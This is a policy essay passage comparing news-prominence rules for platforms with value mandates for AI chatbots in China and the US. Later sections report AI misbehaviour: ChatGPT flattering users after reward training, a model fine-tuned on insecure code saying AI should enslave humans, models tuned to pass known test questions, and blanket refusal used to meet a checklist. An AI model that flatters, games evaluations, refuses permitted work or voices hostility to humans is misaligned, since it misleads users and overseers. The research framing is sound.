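YouTube asked its creators to oppose the plan. *This proposal has YouTube worried about its recommendation algorithm* (Sood, 2026) describes an email warning that the company might have to put certain broadcasters ahead of other videos, regardless of what its system predicts viewers want. The Freelance, the magazine of a journalists' union branch, took the opposite side. Its article *Defend public service broadcasters* (2026) argues that public broadcasters need guaranteed prominence on YouTube because the government also plans to end television broadcasting by aerial, possibly in 2034.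 Viewers would then depend on internet services to find their programs.

American officials objected on free speech grounds to Britain's plan to make platforms promote trusted news. In July Jim Jordan, who chairs the House Judiciary Committee, wrote to the culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, that the plan would create a "tiered information system" and impose costs on American companies (House Judiciary Committee, 2026). In September the US government asked Britain to withdraw any plan to make platforms amplify "government-preferred media", according to The Next Web's *The US asked Britain to drop its plan to promote trusted news*.

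Some critics on the left agree with Jordan about the danger but expect the opposite bias. Jordan fears for speech that is out of political favor, while Tax Research UK's *Debate ammunition* (2026) predicts that the rules would give prominence to outlets with "neoliberal economic assumptions" and marginalize those that challenge them. A list of approved outlets could hurt either group, depending on who controls it.

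### Does promotion amount to suppression?

The US government argues that boosting preferred media has an effect on other outlets that is "not meaningfully different than outright removal". YouTube makes a milder version of this argument, warning that creators would lose reach.

How much independent news channels would lose under a prominence rule depends on what the promoted items replace. Suppose that out of every 100 recommendations, 2 are news from public broadcasters, 8 are news from independent channels and 90 are everything else, and a rule raises the public broadcasters' share to 5. If the three extra items replace other recommendations in proportion to their share, everyone else loses about 3% of their recommendations. If they replace only independent news, those channels drop from 8 to 5, a loss of 37.5%.

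Enders Analysis' *Prominence for news online* (2026) notes that news is a small part of what people watch on platforms. A news rule would therefore probably have very little effect on a cooking channel, and YouTube's warning seems overstated for most of its creators. Independent news channels have much more reason to worry. More channels would lose out if the government extended the rule to public broadcasters' drama, sport and children's programs.

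A channel that lost 37.5% of its recommendations would still keep its subscribers and its place in search results, unlike a removed channel. The American comparison is therefore too strong as a general claim, though it is more accurate for a new channel that has no subscribers and depends on recommendations.

DCMS replies that prominence is not "a zero-sum game" between broadcasters and creators, because public broadcasters invest in skills and businesses that help the whole industry. That may be true over several years, but it does not help a creator whose video loses its place today, because the screen still has the same number of places.

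Defenders can more convincingly point out that platforms already move creators up and down whenever they change their ranking. X did this when it changed the weight on replies, and no law required it to. But a company and a government have different reasons for such decisions. Ministers have a direct interest in how the news covers them, particularly during a riot or an election, when the British government thinks prominence matters most.

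### Who is trustworthy?

The Online Safety Act's definition identifies publishers whose content is exempt from certain safety duties, so including a few too many does little harm. CCIA points out that including too many is a greater risk under a prominence rule. If too many outlets qualify, the benefit disappears, and if too few do, a regulator is deciding which outlets get an advantage in the news market. Germany's list of public value services shows how too many can qualify, since the authorities admitted more than four in five applicants in the first round.

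A stricter test would reopen an old British argument about regulating newspapers. After a public inquiry into phone hacking by journalists, Britain set up the Press Recognition Panel to approve independent press regulators. It has approved only one, Impress, which the largest newspapers have refused to join. The panel told DCMS that the Online Safety Act's definition is too broad because it treats publishers with independent oversight the same as those that handle complaints in-house or through a body the industry controls.

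The News Media Association, which represents many national and regional newspapers, wants a guarantee that prominence will never depend on joining an approved regulator. It calls letting officials define trustworthy news "press regulation by the back door". Whittingdale, who as a minister took the Media Act through Parliament, asked for a similar assurance. Their fear is reasonable because the government has suggested attaching new responsibilities to prominence, though it has not mentioned Impress, an approved regulator.

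The government could face an awkward choice over GB News, a television channel popular on the right. Hansard's *Media Green Paper* (2026) records a peer telling the House of Lords that a Labour member of the Commons culture committee had urged Nandy to consider "reining in" the channel, and that Nandy had sidestepped the question. As a licensed broadcaster, GB News would apparently meet the starting definition. The government would then have to either promote a channel that some of its own MPs distrust or narrow the definition to exclude it, and so do what its critics predict.

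Jordan describes the favored outlets as "either approved or explicitly operated by the U.K. government". The government does not operate them, because ministers do not run the BBC's newsroom, and ITV and 5 are commercial companies. But the BBC is not entirely independent of ministers, who help choose its chair and are reviewing the charter that sets its duties and funding.

The National Union of Journalists also worries about the state deciding what is trustworthy. It instead wants platforms to change their algorithms to rank accurate information from "trusted and reputable sources" higher. Someone would still have to decide which sources are reputable, presumably the platforms.

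A legislature can reduce the risk of favoritism by using criteria that anyone can check, such as whether an outlet publishes corrections. But an outlet can have a good complaints procedure and still get a lot wrong. Procedural criteria are safer for press freedom than a judgment of accuracy, but meeting them doesn't establish that an outlet is "trustworthy."

The US government asked Britain who will decide, whether the criteria will be public, whether excluded outlets can appeal, what role media literacy groups will have, and what will stop officials' preferences from shaping the ranking. DCMS has promised an open process with checks and balances, which only begins to answer these questions. A right to appeal to a court would help. Rejected applicants in Germany already have one, although the courts there review whether a service contributes to public value, which is easier to establish than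 whether its content is true.

### Incumbents and newcomers

The News Media Association objects on commercial grounds that platforms would comply in the easiest way, by promoting the BBC and ITV. A newspaper could then spend months uncovering a scandal, only for a broadcaster's short summary to rank above its report. The newspaper would lose traffic to a competitor that already receives public money or other advantages, and would have less reason to investigate the next one.

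The association also doubts that prominence on social media is worth much. On television, a good position brings viewers and therefore advertising revenue, but on a social feed many people read the headline and never click, so the platform keeps most of the value. This is hard to reconcile with the association's argument that broadcasters would gain at newspapers' expense, since they can't gain much if prominence brings publishers little traffic. The association could still be right that newspapers would lose readers to headlines that earn the broadcasters almost nothing.

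CCIA questions whether public broadcasters need help. The BBC has more than 60 million followers on Facebook and more than 30 million subscribers to its main YouTube channels, and ITV's YouTube views in Britain rose 51% in 2025. CCIA says the broadcasters' problem is that they have lost attention to new competitors, and it says the government mistakes this for being hard to find.

That distinction weakens the claim that people who want BBC news cannot get it. But followers can live anywhere in the world, and the figures don't measure whether BBC news reaches British teenagers who have never searched for it. The government's concern includes people like them. Broadcast television now reaches only 43% of 16- to 24-year-olds in a typical week.

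DCMS defends favoring public broadcasters as compensation for their obligations. The broadcasters must provide impartial news and make original British programs, which is expensive, and prominence has traditionally been part of what they receive in return. Their income from the license fee and broadcast advertising has fallen by more than a quarter in real terms since 2016. If prominence has no value online, the commercial broadcasters may eventually decide that the obligations are no longer worth accepting.

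The government has also suggested letting other providers, including YouTube channels, become public service media. This would partly answer the complaint that the rules protect incumbents, but officials would have to judge many more applicants. The government could not easily satisfy both the people who want a wider list and the people who don't want officials to choose who is on it.

The News Media Association, the BBC and Whittingdale all point to the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 as another route. The Act lets Britain's competition authority impose conduct rules on the most powerful digital companies. The authority has already ordered Google to give publishers more control over how search and AI features use their content. The association wants similar rules for Meta, YouTube and TikTok, so that publishers can learn how the ranking works, get more data about readers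 and display their brands more clearly.

This would improve publishers' bargaining position without anyone having to define trustworthy news. It would not guarantee that more people see accurate reporting during a riot, so it would serve the government's commercial aim more than its democratic one.

### The companies' rights

Platforms can also argue that the state may not take over a ranking because it is their own speech or their own business. American courts have developed the speech argument furthest.

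In 1992 Congress required cable companies to carry local television stations, and larger systems had to set aside up to a third of their channels. The US Supreme Court accepted in *Turner Broadcasting System v. FCC* (1994) that choosing channels is a form of speech. But it found that the law did not depend on what the stations broadcast, so the government had to show only that the rule served an important interest and did not burden much more speech than necessary. In 1997 the Court held, by five votes to four, that the government had shown this.

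Evidence that the burden was small mattered in *Turner*. Cable systems had met 87% of their new obligations with spare channels, and about 94.5% of systems had not dropped any programming. A feed has no spare channels, because moving one item up pushes another down. *Turner* is therefore a better precedent for requiring a television to include an app than for requiring a feed to promote a video.

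In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court reviewed Florida and Texas laws that restricted how social media companies moderate content. It sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered. But a majority said that a platform is expressing itself, much like a newspaper editor, when it selects and orders posts according to its own content standards, and that Texas could not interfere merely because it wanted a different balance of views. An American law that made YouTube promote "trustworthy" news would probably fail, because it would depend on judgments about the news itself.

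The majority left open whether free speech protection covers an algorithm that only gives users what their behavior suggests they want. This is awkward for platforms such as YouTube, which defends its recommendations to users and creators as a reflection of what viewers want. In an American court, it would do better to present them as its own editorial judgments. Most feeds reflect both viewer preferences and editorial judgment, so the two arguments are compatible, but the more a feed merely predicts what people will watch, the weaker the platform's free speech claim.

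European law gives governments more room to impose such rules. Article 16 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights recognizes the freedom to conduct a business "in accordance with Union law and national laws". Governments can limit this freedom for a public purpose if the limit is proportionate. In *Sky Österreich* (2013), the EU's Court of Justice upheld a rule that made a pay-TV company let rivals use short extracts of football matches in their news, even though the company had bought exclusive rights. Under the rule, it could charge rivals only the cost of providing access.

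In *UPC Belgium* (2007), the same court accepted that cultural policy can justify must-carry rules, but it required a transparent procedure with objective, non-discriminatory criteria known in advance. Those conditions concern much the same issues as the questions the US government asked Britain.

A company that challenged a ranking rule in the EU would therefore probably have to attack the rule's details rather than its principle. The burden the rule imposes would matter, and it can vary widely with the wording, as in the earlier example of a row of five films. Neither the American cases nor the EU Charter binds Britain, which protects free expression under the European Convention on Human Rights and also allows proportionate restrictions.

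### Money and trade

In Canada, foreign streaming services have fought hardest against mandatory payments. In June 2024 the CRTC ordered larger services without ties to a Canadian broadcaster to pay 5% of their Canadian revenue into funds for domestic content. Apple, Amazon, Spotify and a trade body for the Hollywood studios challenged the order in the Federal Court of Appeal. The court suspended some of the payments that December and heard the case in June 2025. The case was about the payments, so it did not test whether the CRTC can require services to make Canadian films easier to find.

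Trade pressure has since become at least as important as the lawsuit. The Canadian government plans to replace the payments with public money, which would give the companies much of what they wanted. But the Canadian and US governments still disagree about whether their dispute is over the payments or the visibility of Canadian content.

Britain may face similar pressure. The Next Web describes the American submission as part of a campaign against foreign regulation of technology companies, in which President Trump threatened 100% tariffs over taxes on digital services. The submission praises Britain's record on regulation and then warns about damage to the country's reputation, but it does not threaten tariffs.

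The US government also argues that authoritarian regimes could use a British law as a template. They probably don't need one, but Britain would find it harder to criticize them if it had its own list of approved news sources. CCIA argues that because British programs sell well abroad, Britain could lose out if many other countries followed its example and required platforms to favor their own broadcasters.

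### Overriding the user

Platforms say rules like the British one "could override user choice", according to The Star's *UK considers forcing social media firms to prioritise trusted news* (2026). CCIA adds that people may skip or block news they did not ask for, and so see it less often than before. Others may leave for a service the rule does not cover. The News Media Association also expects many people to ignore or block such news, and asks how platforms could show people their local news without intrusive tracking.

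Nobody has tested these predictions on a news rule imposed by law. The Google trial of reserved slots for new videos suggests that extra exposure need not backfire when the system matches videos to viewers. But a government worried about misinformation especially wants to reach people who don't normally watch the news. DCMS plans to test several ways of making news prominent. A good test would measure how many people block the promoted outlets as well as how many watch them.

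If there has to be a prominence rule, CCIA would prefer that users be able to switch it off. This would answer much of the objection, because the rule would change what people see by default but anyone with a firm preference could opt out. It would also make the rule a weaker remedy for misinformation, since people who deeply distrust the BBC would probably be among the first to opt out.

Australia has proposed nearly the opposite remedy. In September 2026 it published a draft law that would make platforms prompt users to turn off algorithmic ranking, with penalties above A$100 million, according to The Next Web. Google is testing a third approach, Preferred Sources, which lets readers pick the publishers they want to see more of. Neither approach requires an official list of trustworthy news, but people who never choose a news source may still see very little news.

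## Laws that require values of feeds and chatbots in China and the United States

Most of the rules described so far favor something officials can list, such as European films or the BBC's app. China and the United States have also written rules that name a value and leave companies to decide which posts or answers express it. China did this for feeds in 2022 and for chatbots in 2023. The United States has done it only for the AI models that federal agencies buy.

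### Mainstream values in the feed

Four Chinese agencies, led by the Cyberspace Administration of China, issued rules on recommendation algorithms that took effect on March 1, 2022. The rules cover feeds, search, rankings and the software that assigns jobs to workers. Article 6 imposes a duty to "uphold mainstream value orientations" and "vigorously disseminate positive energy" (*Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*, translated by Toner, Creemers and Webster, 2022). The second phrase is an official slogan for uplifting and patriotic stories.

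The provisions never define mainstream values, but Article 11 requires platforms to show them on front pages and in hot-search lists, selected topics, topic rankings and pop-up windows. The article works as a prominence rule without a list of qualifying content. It also sets no required share for that content, so nobody can calculate whether a platform complies.

Article 11 requires platforms to let staff intervene manually but otherwise leaves the choice of method to them. An editor could pin an official report to the top of the hot-search list, or engineers could add a bonus to the score of approved posts, if someone had labeled them. Article 12 encourages other techniques, including what the translation calls "content de-weighting". The Chinese term, 去重, usually means removing duplicates, which fits better with the technique listed next to it, spreading similar items out. On that reading,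 Article 12 is about variety and has little to do with demoting unwanted views.

Article 14 prohibits platforms from using algorithms to manipulate search rankings or control hot-search lists in order to influence public opinion. Platforms must intervene in hot-search lists to promote mainstream values, but may not do so for their own purposes. Moving a topic from tenth place to first can be required or prohibited, depending on what officials think of the topic.

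For news, the government does keep a list of approved organizations, and Article 13 bars platforms from distributing news from any others. This goes well beyond anything Britain has proposed. Article 17 lets users switch off personalized recommendations and delete the interest tags a platform has given them. But the front-page duty doesn't depend on personalization, so users who do this would probably still see the promoted items.

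Platforms able to sway public opinion must file a description of their algorithm and a self-assessment with the authorities. A platform that doesn't file can be fined 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (very roughly $1,400 to $14,000). The provisions refer only to other laws for the penalty for failing to promote mainstream values. A company can't tell from the text what would satisfy this duty or what the penalty would be, so a cautious company has a reason to promote more official content than the authorities have asked for. In *Great Disappearance Acts*, Friedmann (2026) examines the provisions as a remedy for shadow banning, the practice of quietly making someone's posts less visible, and considers them a partial solution that falls short on fairness, transparency and redress.

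### Official videos on Douyin

The best count of official content on a Chinese platform predates the provisions. Lu and Pan (2022), in *The Pervasive Presence of Chinese Government Content on Douyin Trending Videos*, studied Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app. Every hour from March 18 to June 17, 2020, they recorded the 50 topics on its trending page. They later collected the 50,813 videos on those topics and set aside the ones about Covid-19.

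Accounts affiliated with the government, the Communist Party or state media made 42.5% of the remaining videos. Ordinary users made 30.8%, celebrities 14.7% and non-official media 12.0%. The official category is broad because the state owns most Chinese broadcasters and newspapers. Lu and Pan's averages imply that government and Party bodies made only about 13% of the official videos, while state television, radio and similar outlets made well over half.

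Lu and Pan defined propaganda very broadly, as anything about the Chinese state, including a notice of road closures in Beijing, and anything that made foreign countries look bad. Even so, only 33.7% of the official videos were propaganda, or about 14% of all trending videos. Another 30% of the official videos were human interest stories, and 10.4% were entertainment.

Officials may have made plenty of propaganda that didn't trend. To test this, Lu and Pan looked at topics that only official accounts had covered, which they thought the state was more likely to have placed on the list. Propaganda's share of the videos from government and Party accounts rose, but only to 49.8%. This is only indirect support for the idea that officials make light content on purpose, since a topic may attract only official accounts because it is dull.

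The state could already get topics onto the list. In 2018, for example, Douyin and the Ministry of Public Security promoted a topic to ask users to salute the police and army. The 2022 provisions therefore turned an existing practice into a general duty. Finding out whether the duty made a difference would require repeating the count with data from after March 2022. Counting views would also help, because a video can be on a trending page without many people watching it.

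*Propaganda from the Bottom Up*, a summary from the Stanford research center SCCEI, describes a later study by Lu, Pan and two colleagues of more than five million videos from official Douyin accounts. Local governments' videos focused more on everyday good deeds than on ideology or nationalism, and they received more likes, shares and comments than the central government's videos. When a central account posted a video that matched a local one, the local account had usually posted it first.

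This evidence shows which official videos people like when compared with other official videos. It doesn't show that the videos changed anyone's opinions. But it suggests how a duty to spread "positive energy" can become easy to meet. One trending topic in the 2020 data was about a delivery man who rescued six people who had fainted, a popular and uplifting kind of story that has no connection with the Party. Lu and Pan suggest that light content may bring official accounts a bigger audience for their propaganda, or may make them harder to take seriously.

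### From core values to a pass mark

China's Interim Measures for generative AI, issued in 2023, require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". The Party officially lists twelve, including prosperity, democracy, harmony and patriotism. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* explains that the Measures govern these services directly, while technical documents set out the practical requirements. The main technical document is now a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on November 1, 2025.

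CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026), a translation by a research center at Georgetown University, shows how the standard makes the values testable. It lists 31 risks. Eight of them come under the heading of content that violates core socialist values:

- inciting people to overthrow the socialist system
- endangering national security or harming the country's image
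- encouraging separatism or undermining national unity
- promoting terrorism or extremism
- promoting ethnic hatred
- promoting violence or pornography
- spreading false and harmful information
- anything else the law prohibits

The other 23 risks cover discrimination, commercial violations such as copyright infringement, harm to individuals, and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. An answer passes if it avoids the listed risks, even if it doesn't express harmony or patriotism, so the absence of certain violations serves as a proxy for a set of positive values. Many countries restrict some of the same content, such as incitement to terrorism, but "harming the national image" could cover ordinary political criticism.

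The standard tests a model with three banks of questions:

| Bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that might produce risky content | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers contain none of the 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The 90% figure is in the main text. The refusal figures and the sizes of the banks are in an appendix of reference methods, so they are less clearly binding. The "T" in the standard's number means the whole document is recommended, but its introduction links it to the registration of chatbots, so a company would take a considerable risk by ignoring it.

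Without the cap on wrongful refusals, the easiest way to comply would be to refuse every question. A model that did so would usually pass the first test and certainly pass the second, but it would fail the third, whose questions must cover subjects including China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs". A chatbot therefore can't avoid politics altogether. But the third test measures only whether the model answers, so it can pass by giving the official account of the political system, whereas blunt criticism might count as harm to the national image under the first test.

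A model can also reach the overall pass mark despite doing badly on one subject. The first bank needs only 50 questions on each of the eight values risks, or 400 out of 2,000. A random sample of 1,000 would then contain about 200 questions on values. A model could give forbidden answers to 100 of those and still score 90% if it got everything else right. Officials who saw those answers would probably not register the chatbot, which suggests that their judgment matters more than the percentage.

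The assessor builds the question banks, and the standard does not require the questions to be published. A company assessing its own model could put a difficult question about the Cultural Revolution in the "refuse" bank or the "answer" bank, or leave it out. The standard also suggests using a bank of test questions to improve the model and then testing it again. A model improved this way may score well on those questions without behaving much better elsewhere. Assessors are supposed to update the banks at least once a month, which should reduce the problem if the new questions differ substantially from the old ones.

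Before training, a company must sample each source of data and reject the whole source if more than 5% of it contains illegal or "unhealthy" information. The 90% pass mark then applies to the model's output before any filtering, which makes it harder to meet the standard by only adding a keyword filter. People abroad who download a Chinese model and run it themselves may therefore get answers that the standard has influenced, even without the filters in the company's own app.

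A high score under the standard is weak evidence of what a model will say about Taiwan or Tiananmen. To find out, a researcher would have to ask many models the same questions in Chinese and English, record refusals, and check the other answers for errors and omissions. A difference between Chinese and American models would not be enough to show that the law caused it, because their training data also differ. A stronger test would compare versions of one model from before and after the company prepared it for registration.

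The drafters of these rules included Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek, along with universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. CSET doubts that the stricter requirements can be enforced, because Chinese developers compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

### Neutrality for the federal buyer

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (White House, 2025), on July 23, 2025. The order describes "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI) as one of the most pervasive and destructive ideologies in AI. One of its examples is a model that refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made such images for other groups. According to the order, the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market but has an obligation not to buy ones that sacrifice accuracy to ideology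 (Federal Register, 2025).

The order sets out two principles for the language models that agencies buy. "Truth-seeking" means a model answers factual questions truthfully, prioritizes accuracy and objectivity, and admits uncertainty when the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" means it does not slant its answers toward a dogma. Developers may not intentionally build in "partisan or ideological judgments" unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. This exception seems to let developers keep a contested judgment if they are open about it.

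The White House budget office turned the principles into purchasing rules in December 2025. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) requires agencies to ask every vendor for an acceptable use policy, a summary of how the developer trained and tested the model, guidance for users, and a way for users to report answers that violate the principles. Most large developers already publish the first three.

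An agency that wants more information can ask for the hidden instructions the model receives before each conversation, the kinds of answers its filters block, and the results of bias tests. One suggested test uses pairs of political prompts, such as requests for a poem praising a Republican president and another praising a Democrat, to see whether the model treats them alike.

Paired prompts can reveal a double standard, including the one in the order's example about images, but they do not show which way to correct it. A model that refuses to write either poem is as even-handed as one that writes both, just as Meta could equalize the audience for a housing ad by showing it to fewer people. The American guidance does not limit refusals, though agencies can ask for helpfulness scores. It also sets no pass mark, so two agencies could reach opposite conclusions from the same results.

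Vendors still face penalties. Agencies should make the relevant terms a condition of payment, so that they can end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. Under the White House order, the vendor gets a reasonable period to fix the problem and must pay for removing the model if it doesn't.

Defenders of the order can argue that a customer is entitled to choose what it buys, and that federal employees need a tool that answers questions without adding political opinions. This argument is strong for the truth-seeking principle but weaker for neutrality, because the order uses one side's ideas as its example of dogma. A model that explains the case for DEI fairly might look neutral to one official and "woke" to another, so a vendor that wants to keep its contract has a reason to guess what the current administration would prefer. A later administration could name a different dogma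 and keep the rest of the wording.

### How the wording changed in 2026

The wording became milder as the order moved through the government. The order's definition of neutrality gives DEI as an example of a dogma, but the budget office's version leaves the example out. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, made the next change in a draft contract clause. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that the clause repeated the "unbiased AI principles" and that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to parts of the draft.

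The final clause took effect on October 19, 2026. According to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), the phrase "unbiased AI principles" has mostly disappeared from it, along with the ban on partisan judgments. Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to build a model that answers factual questions accurately and indicates uncertainty. They must also tell the government within seven days about a change that significantly increases bias. If the government ends a contract because of a violation, the contractor pays removal costs of at most 25% of the affected order's value.

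But the government also reserved the right to run its own automated tests for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content, and other factors determined by the Government". It can suspend a model at any time, whereas the June draft allowed a suspension only until the contractor had dealt with the problem. The lighter duty on developers may suit companies that feared liability for an undefined bias, but the government's wider discretion makes it harder for them to predict which answers will cause trouble. Some commenters were relieved, as the title of Will's *'Hallelujah'* (2026) shows, but they still worried about how the clause would work in practice.

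Other departments have kept the original terms. The Department of Energy (2026) told its contracting staff in May to include both principles in new orders for language models. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that the Pentagon issued contract templates on October 20 and reminded its buyers that compliance is mandatory. Pentagon staff can adapt the templates to the risk of each purchase.

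The GSA issued its clause as a temporary departure from its usual regulations, and a formal rulemaking has to follow, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert by the law firm Wiley. The budget office's guidance expires in December 2027 unless the office's director extends it.

### Who decides, and how a company can object

| | Chinese feeds | Chinese chatbots | Models US agencies buy |
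|---|---|---|---|
| Who defines the value | Officials, largely case by case | A national standard that officials, universities and companies drafted | The president's order, then each agency |
| What officials can check | The company's filing and what appears on key pages | Training data, answers and refusals | Vendors' documents and the results of any tests |
| What the public can see | The duty and some details from the filing | The method and pass marks, but not the questions | The list of documents, but no common test |
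| How a company can object | Through general administrative law | By helping to draft the standard, or through general administrative law | By commenting on drafts, correcting the problem or bringing a contract claim |

China's standard for chatbots is more exact than anything in the American rules, so a developer can estimate its score in advance. But only the counting is exact, because somebody still has to decide whether an answer harms the national image. A company that disagrees with that decision has no independent body within the system to appeal to. American vendors have more ways to resist, and their objections evidently helped to change the GSA's clause.

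The biggest difference is that a Chinese developer that refuses can't lawfully offer its chatbot to the Chinese public, while an American developer that refuses loses a large customer but can still sell the same chatbot to everyone else. The American rule could still affect ordinary users if developers found it cheaper to build one model for everybody. They may not need to, because the budget office's guidance allows an agency to add instructions to a standard model.

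A developer that wanted to sell the same model in both countries would have a harder time. A fair account of criticisms of the Chinese political system might satisfy the American principle of truth-seeking but fail the Chinese content test. The developer could train a separate version for China, but an American agency might still ask about it, because the extra evidence that agencies can request includes any changes a vendor made to comply with another government's rules, including China's and the European Union's.

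## Where the comparison with AI models holds and where it fails

The history of ranking rules is useful for predicting the effects of AI rules only if the two kinds of system are alike in the right ways. The inference has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Several governments have made ranking systems serve a public value.
2. Those rules often changed what they counted, while their effect on the value itself is mostly unknown.
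3. Some governments now require AI models to respect certain values too.
4. AI models resemble ranking systems in the respects that produced those results.
5. So AI rules will probably change what they count, with an equally uncertain effect on the value.

The fourth premise is the doubtful one. The relevant differences between a chatbot and a streaming menu are how a value gets into the system and how anyone outside the company can tell whether it did.

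### What the two have in common

Feeds and chatbots both maximize a learned stand-in for what people want. A feed ranks posts by predicted reactions. A chatbot first learns to predict text, and its developer then commonly trains it to write answers that score well with a reward model, a second model that predicts which answers people will prefer. People like to hear that they are right, so flattery can raise this score much as clickbait raises predicted reactions. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT within days because it flattered users. The company later explained that it had started using their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward.

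Even the arithmetic of a bonus carries over. Developers usually limit how far this training can move the model from its earlier behavior. In the ideal solution to that problem, the new probability of an answer is proportional to

old probability × e^(reward / β),

where β sets how strongly training holds the model back. Suppose 20% of a model's answers to a question express a required value, all answers otherwise earn the same reward, and the developer adds a bonus equal to β for expressing the value. The odds of getting such an answer rise by a factor of about 2.7, from 0.25 to 0.68, so the share doubles to about 40%. As with domestic films, somebody has to choose either the bonus or the share.

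Somebody also has to turn the value into something measurable, and the result will leave things out. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare a badly specified reward to an incomplete contract, one that does not cover every situation. Almost all contracts between people are incomplete, but law, custom and common sense fill the gaps. If an employer pays a worker to carry boxes across a room and there is a vase in the way, the worker walks around it, even if the contract doesn't mention it. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no reason to avoid the vase. *Learning from Learning Machines* (2020) calls the unattainable ideal a "complete contingent contract", which would specify the right action in every case.

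The British quota of 1927 was an incomplete contract in this sense, since it specified feet of film but not quality. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply to AI a standard economic result about such contracts: if a job has several parts and the employer can measure only one, a strong reward for that part draws effort away from the rest, and a weaker reward may work better. A high pass mark for refusing forbidden questions could similarly make a chatbot less helpful, which is why the Chinese standard also limits wrongful refusals.

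Companies also choose how to implement the rule, for AI models as for ranking systems. A chatbot's developer can filter the training data, reward certain answers, add written instructions or block finished answers. These choices can settle political questions even though they look technical. Gamba and colleagues compare AI agents with ad blockers, recommenders, automated financial advisers and spam filters. Spam filtering greatly improved people's inboxes, but organized ways to challenge decisions about what counts as spam collapsed. Tools that served their users lasted longer where institutions kept formal ways to object.

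Researchers noticed the similarity between recommenders and other AI systems well before governments wrote rules for chatbots. *What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021) describes recommenders that companies modified for diversity, fairness, well-being and factual accuracy. Companies usually had people label examples, then trained a classifier on the labels. This worked for a variety of problems, but companies tackled them one at a time and seldom involved users. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) lists two open problems that chatbot developers also face: finding better ways to measure values and better ways to resolve conflicts between them.

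### Composing instead of choosing

An engineer who reserves two of five slots for domestic films can be sure that the program will fill them with items labeled domestic, though the label may be a poor proxy for culture. A developer cannot program a value into a language model this directly, and instead supplies examples, rewards or instructions and then has to find out what the model learned from them. Both kinds of rule can fail because the measure doesn't capture the value, but a rule for an AI model can also fail because the model's behavior doesn't match the measure.

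A language model also composes text that nobody has labeled. An inspector can count the domestic films when a chatbot recommends three, but an explanation of why the Roman Republic fell contains nothing comparable to count, so a person or another model has to judge the whole answer.

Suppose a rule forbids politically slanted answers, and 5% of a chatbot's answers are slanted. A classifier catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the neutral ones. Out of 1,000 answers, it flags 45 slanted and 95 neutral ones, so about two-thirds of its flags are wrong. A film catalog can contain mistakes too, but a film keeps its label and the producer can ask for a correction, while most chatbot answers appear once, to one person.

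The contrast is weaker for social media, where posts have no official label. China's requirement that feeds promote "mainstream values" already depends on someone judging unlabeled content. Chatbots are therefore better compared with rules of that kind than with film quotas and app positions, where most of the measurements come from.

In one respect, though, a language model is a more promising subject for law than a ranking system. A streaming service's code only checks a field such as "Canadian: yes", while a model could read a rule and apply its purpose to a case the drafters never considered. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that developers design AI agents to refuse seriously illegal actions, even when the user orders them. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues go further in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026), suggesting that models could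 use lawyers' methods for interpreting unclear rules. This would fill some of the gaps in an incomplete contract, much as courts do.

Asking a model to interpret a term should work best for "fraud" or "theft", where it can learn from statutes and centuries of court decisions. Far fewer statutes and decisions define a phrase such as "ideological neutrality", so a model asked to interpret it would mostly reproduce whatever its developer had taught it about politics.

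### Training that spreads

A company can delete a re-ranking rule and get its old list back, except for whatever the system has since learned from users' reactions. The effects of training an AI model are harder to contain because training changes the same parameters that the model uses for everything else.

*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) showed how far a change to a model can spread. The researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and did not tell the user about them. The training data contained nothing about ethics or politics. Afterward, the model gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of unrelated questions, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave none. In a version published in *Nature* in January 2026, the figure reached 50% for some models.

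One comparison in the experiment matters a great deal for legal mandates. Training on the same insecure code did not have this effect when the users in the examples said they needed it for a computer security class. The model apparently learned something about the kind of assistant that would write such code, and what it learned depended on the reason the users gave.

The effects of harmless training can spread as well. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues trained a model to give outdated names for birds. It then behaved as if it were living in the 19th century and named the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention.

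No published experiment has tested a legal mandate this way. Researchers could train one copy of a model to praise a country's achievements and another to give balanced accounts, then compare their answers about medicine or personal advice. The bird result makes some side effects plausible, but it doesn't show how large they would be or whether they would be bad. Betley and colleagues picked their questions partly to reveal the problem, so 20% is not the rate ordinary users would see.

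The damage may be reversible too. OpenAI researchers found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that a few hundred good examples were enough to restore a model that narrow training had misaligned. But a developer has to notice the problem first, and in the bird case few people would think to test the model's views on the telegraph.

A developer can avoid most of this by using a written instruction, which is easy to delete. An instruction is therefore the closest equivalent to a re-ranking step, though its effects are less predictable, as xAI discovered.

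### Two instructions that misfired

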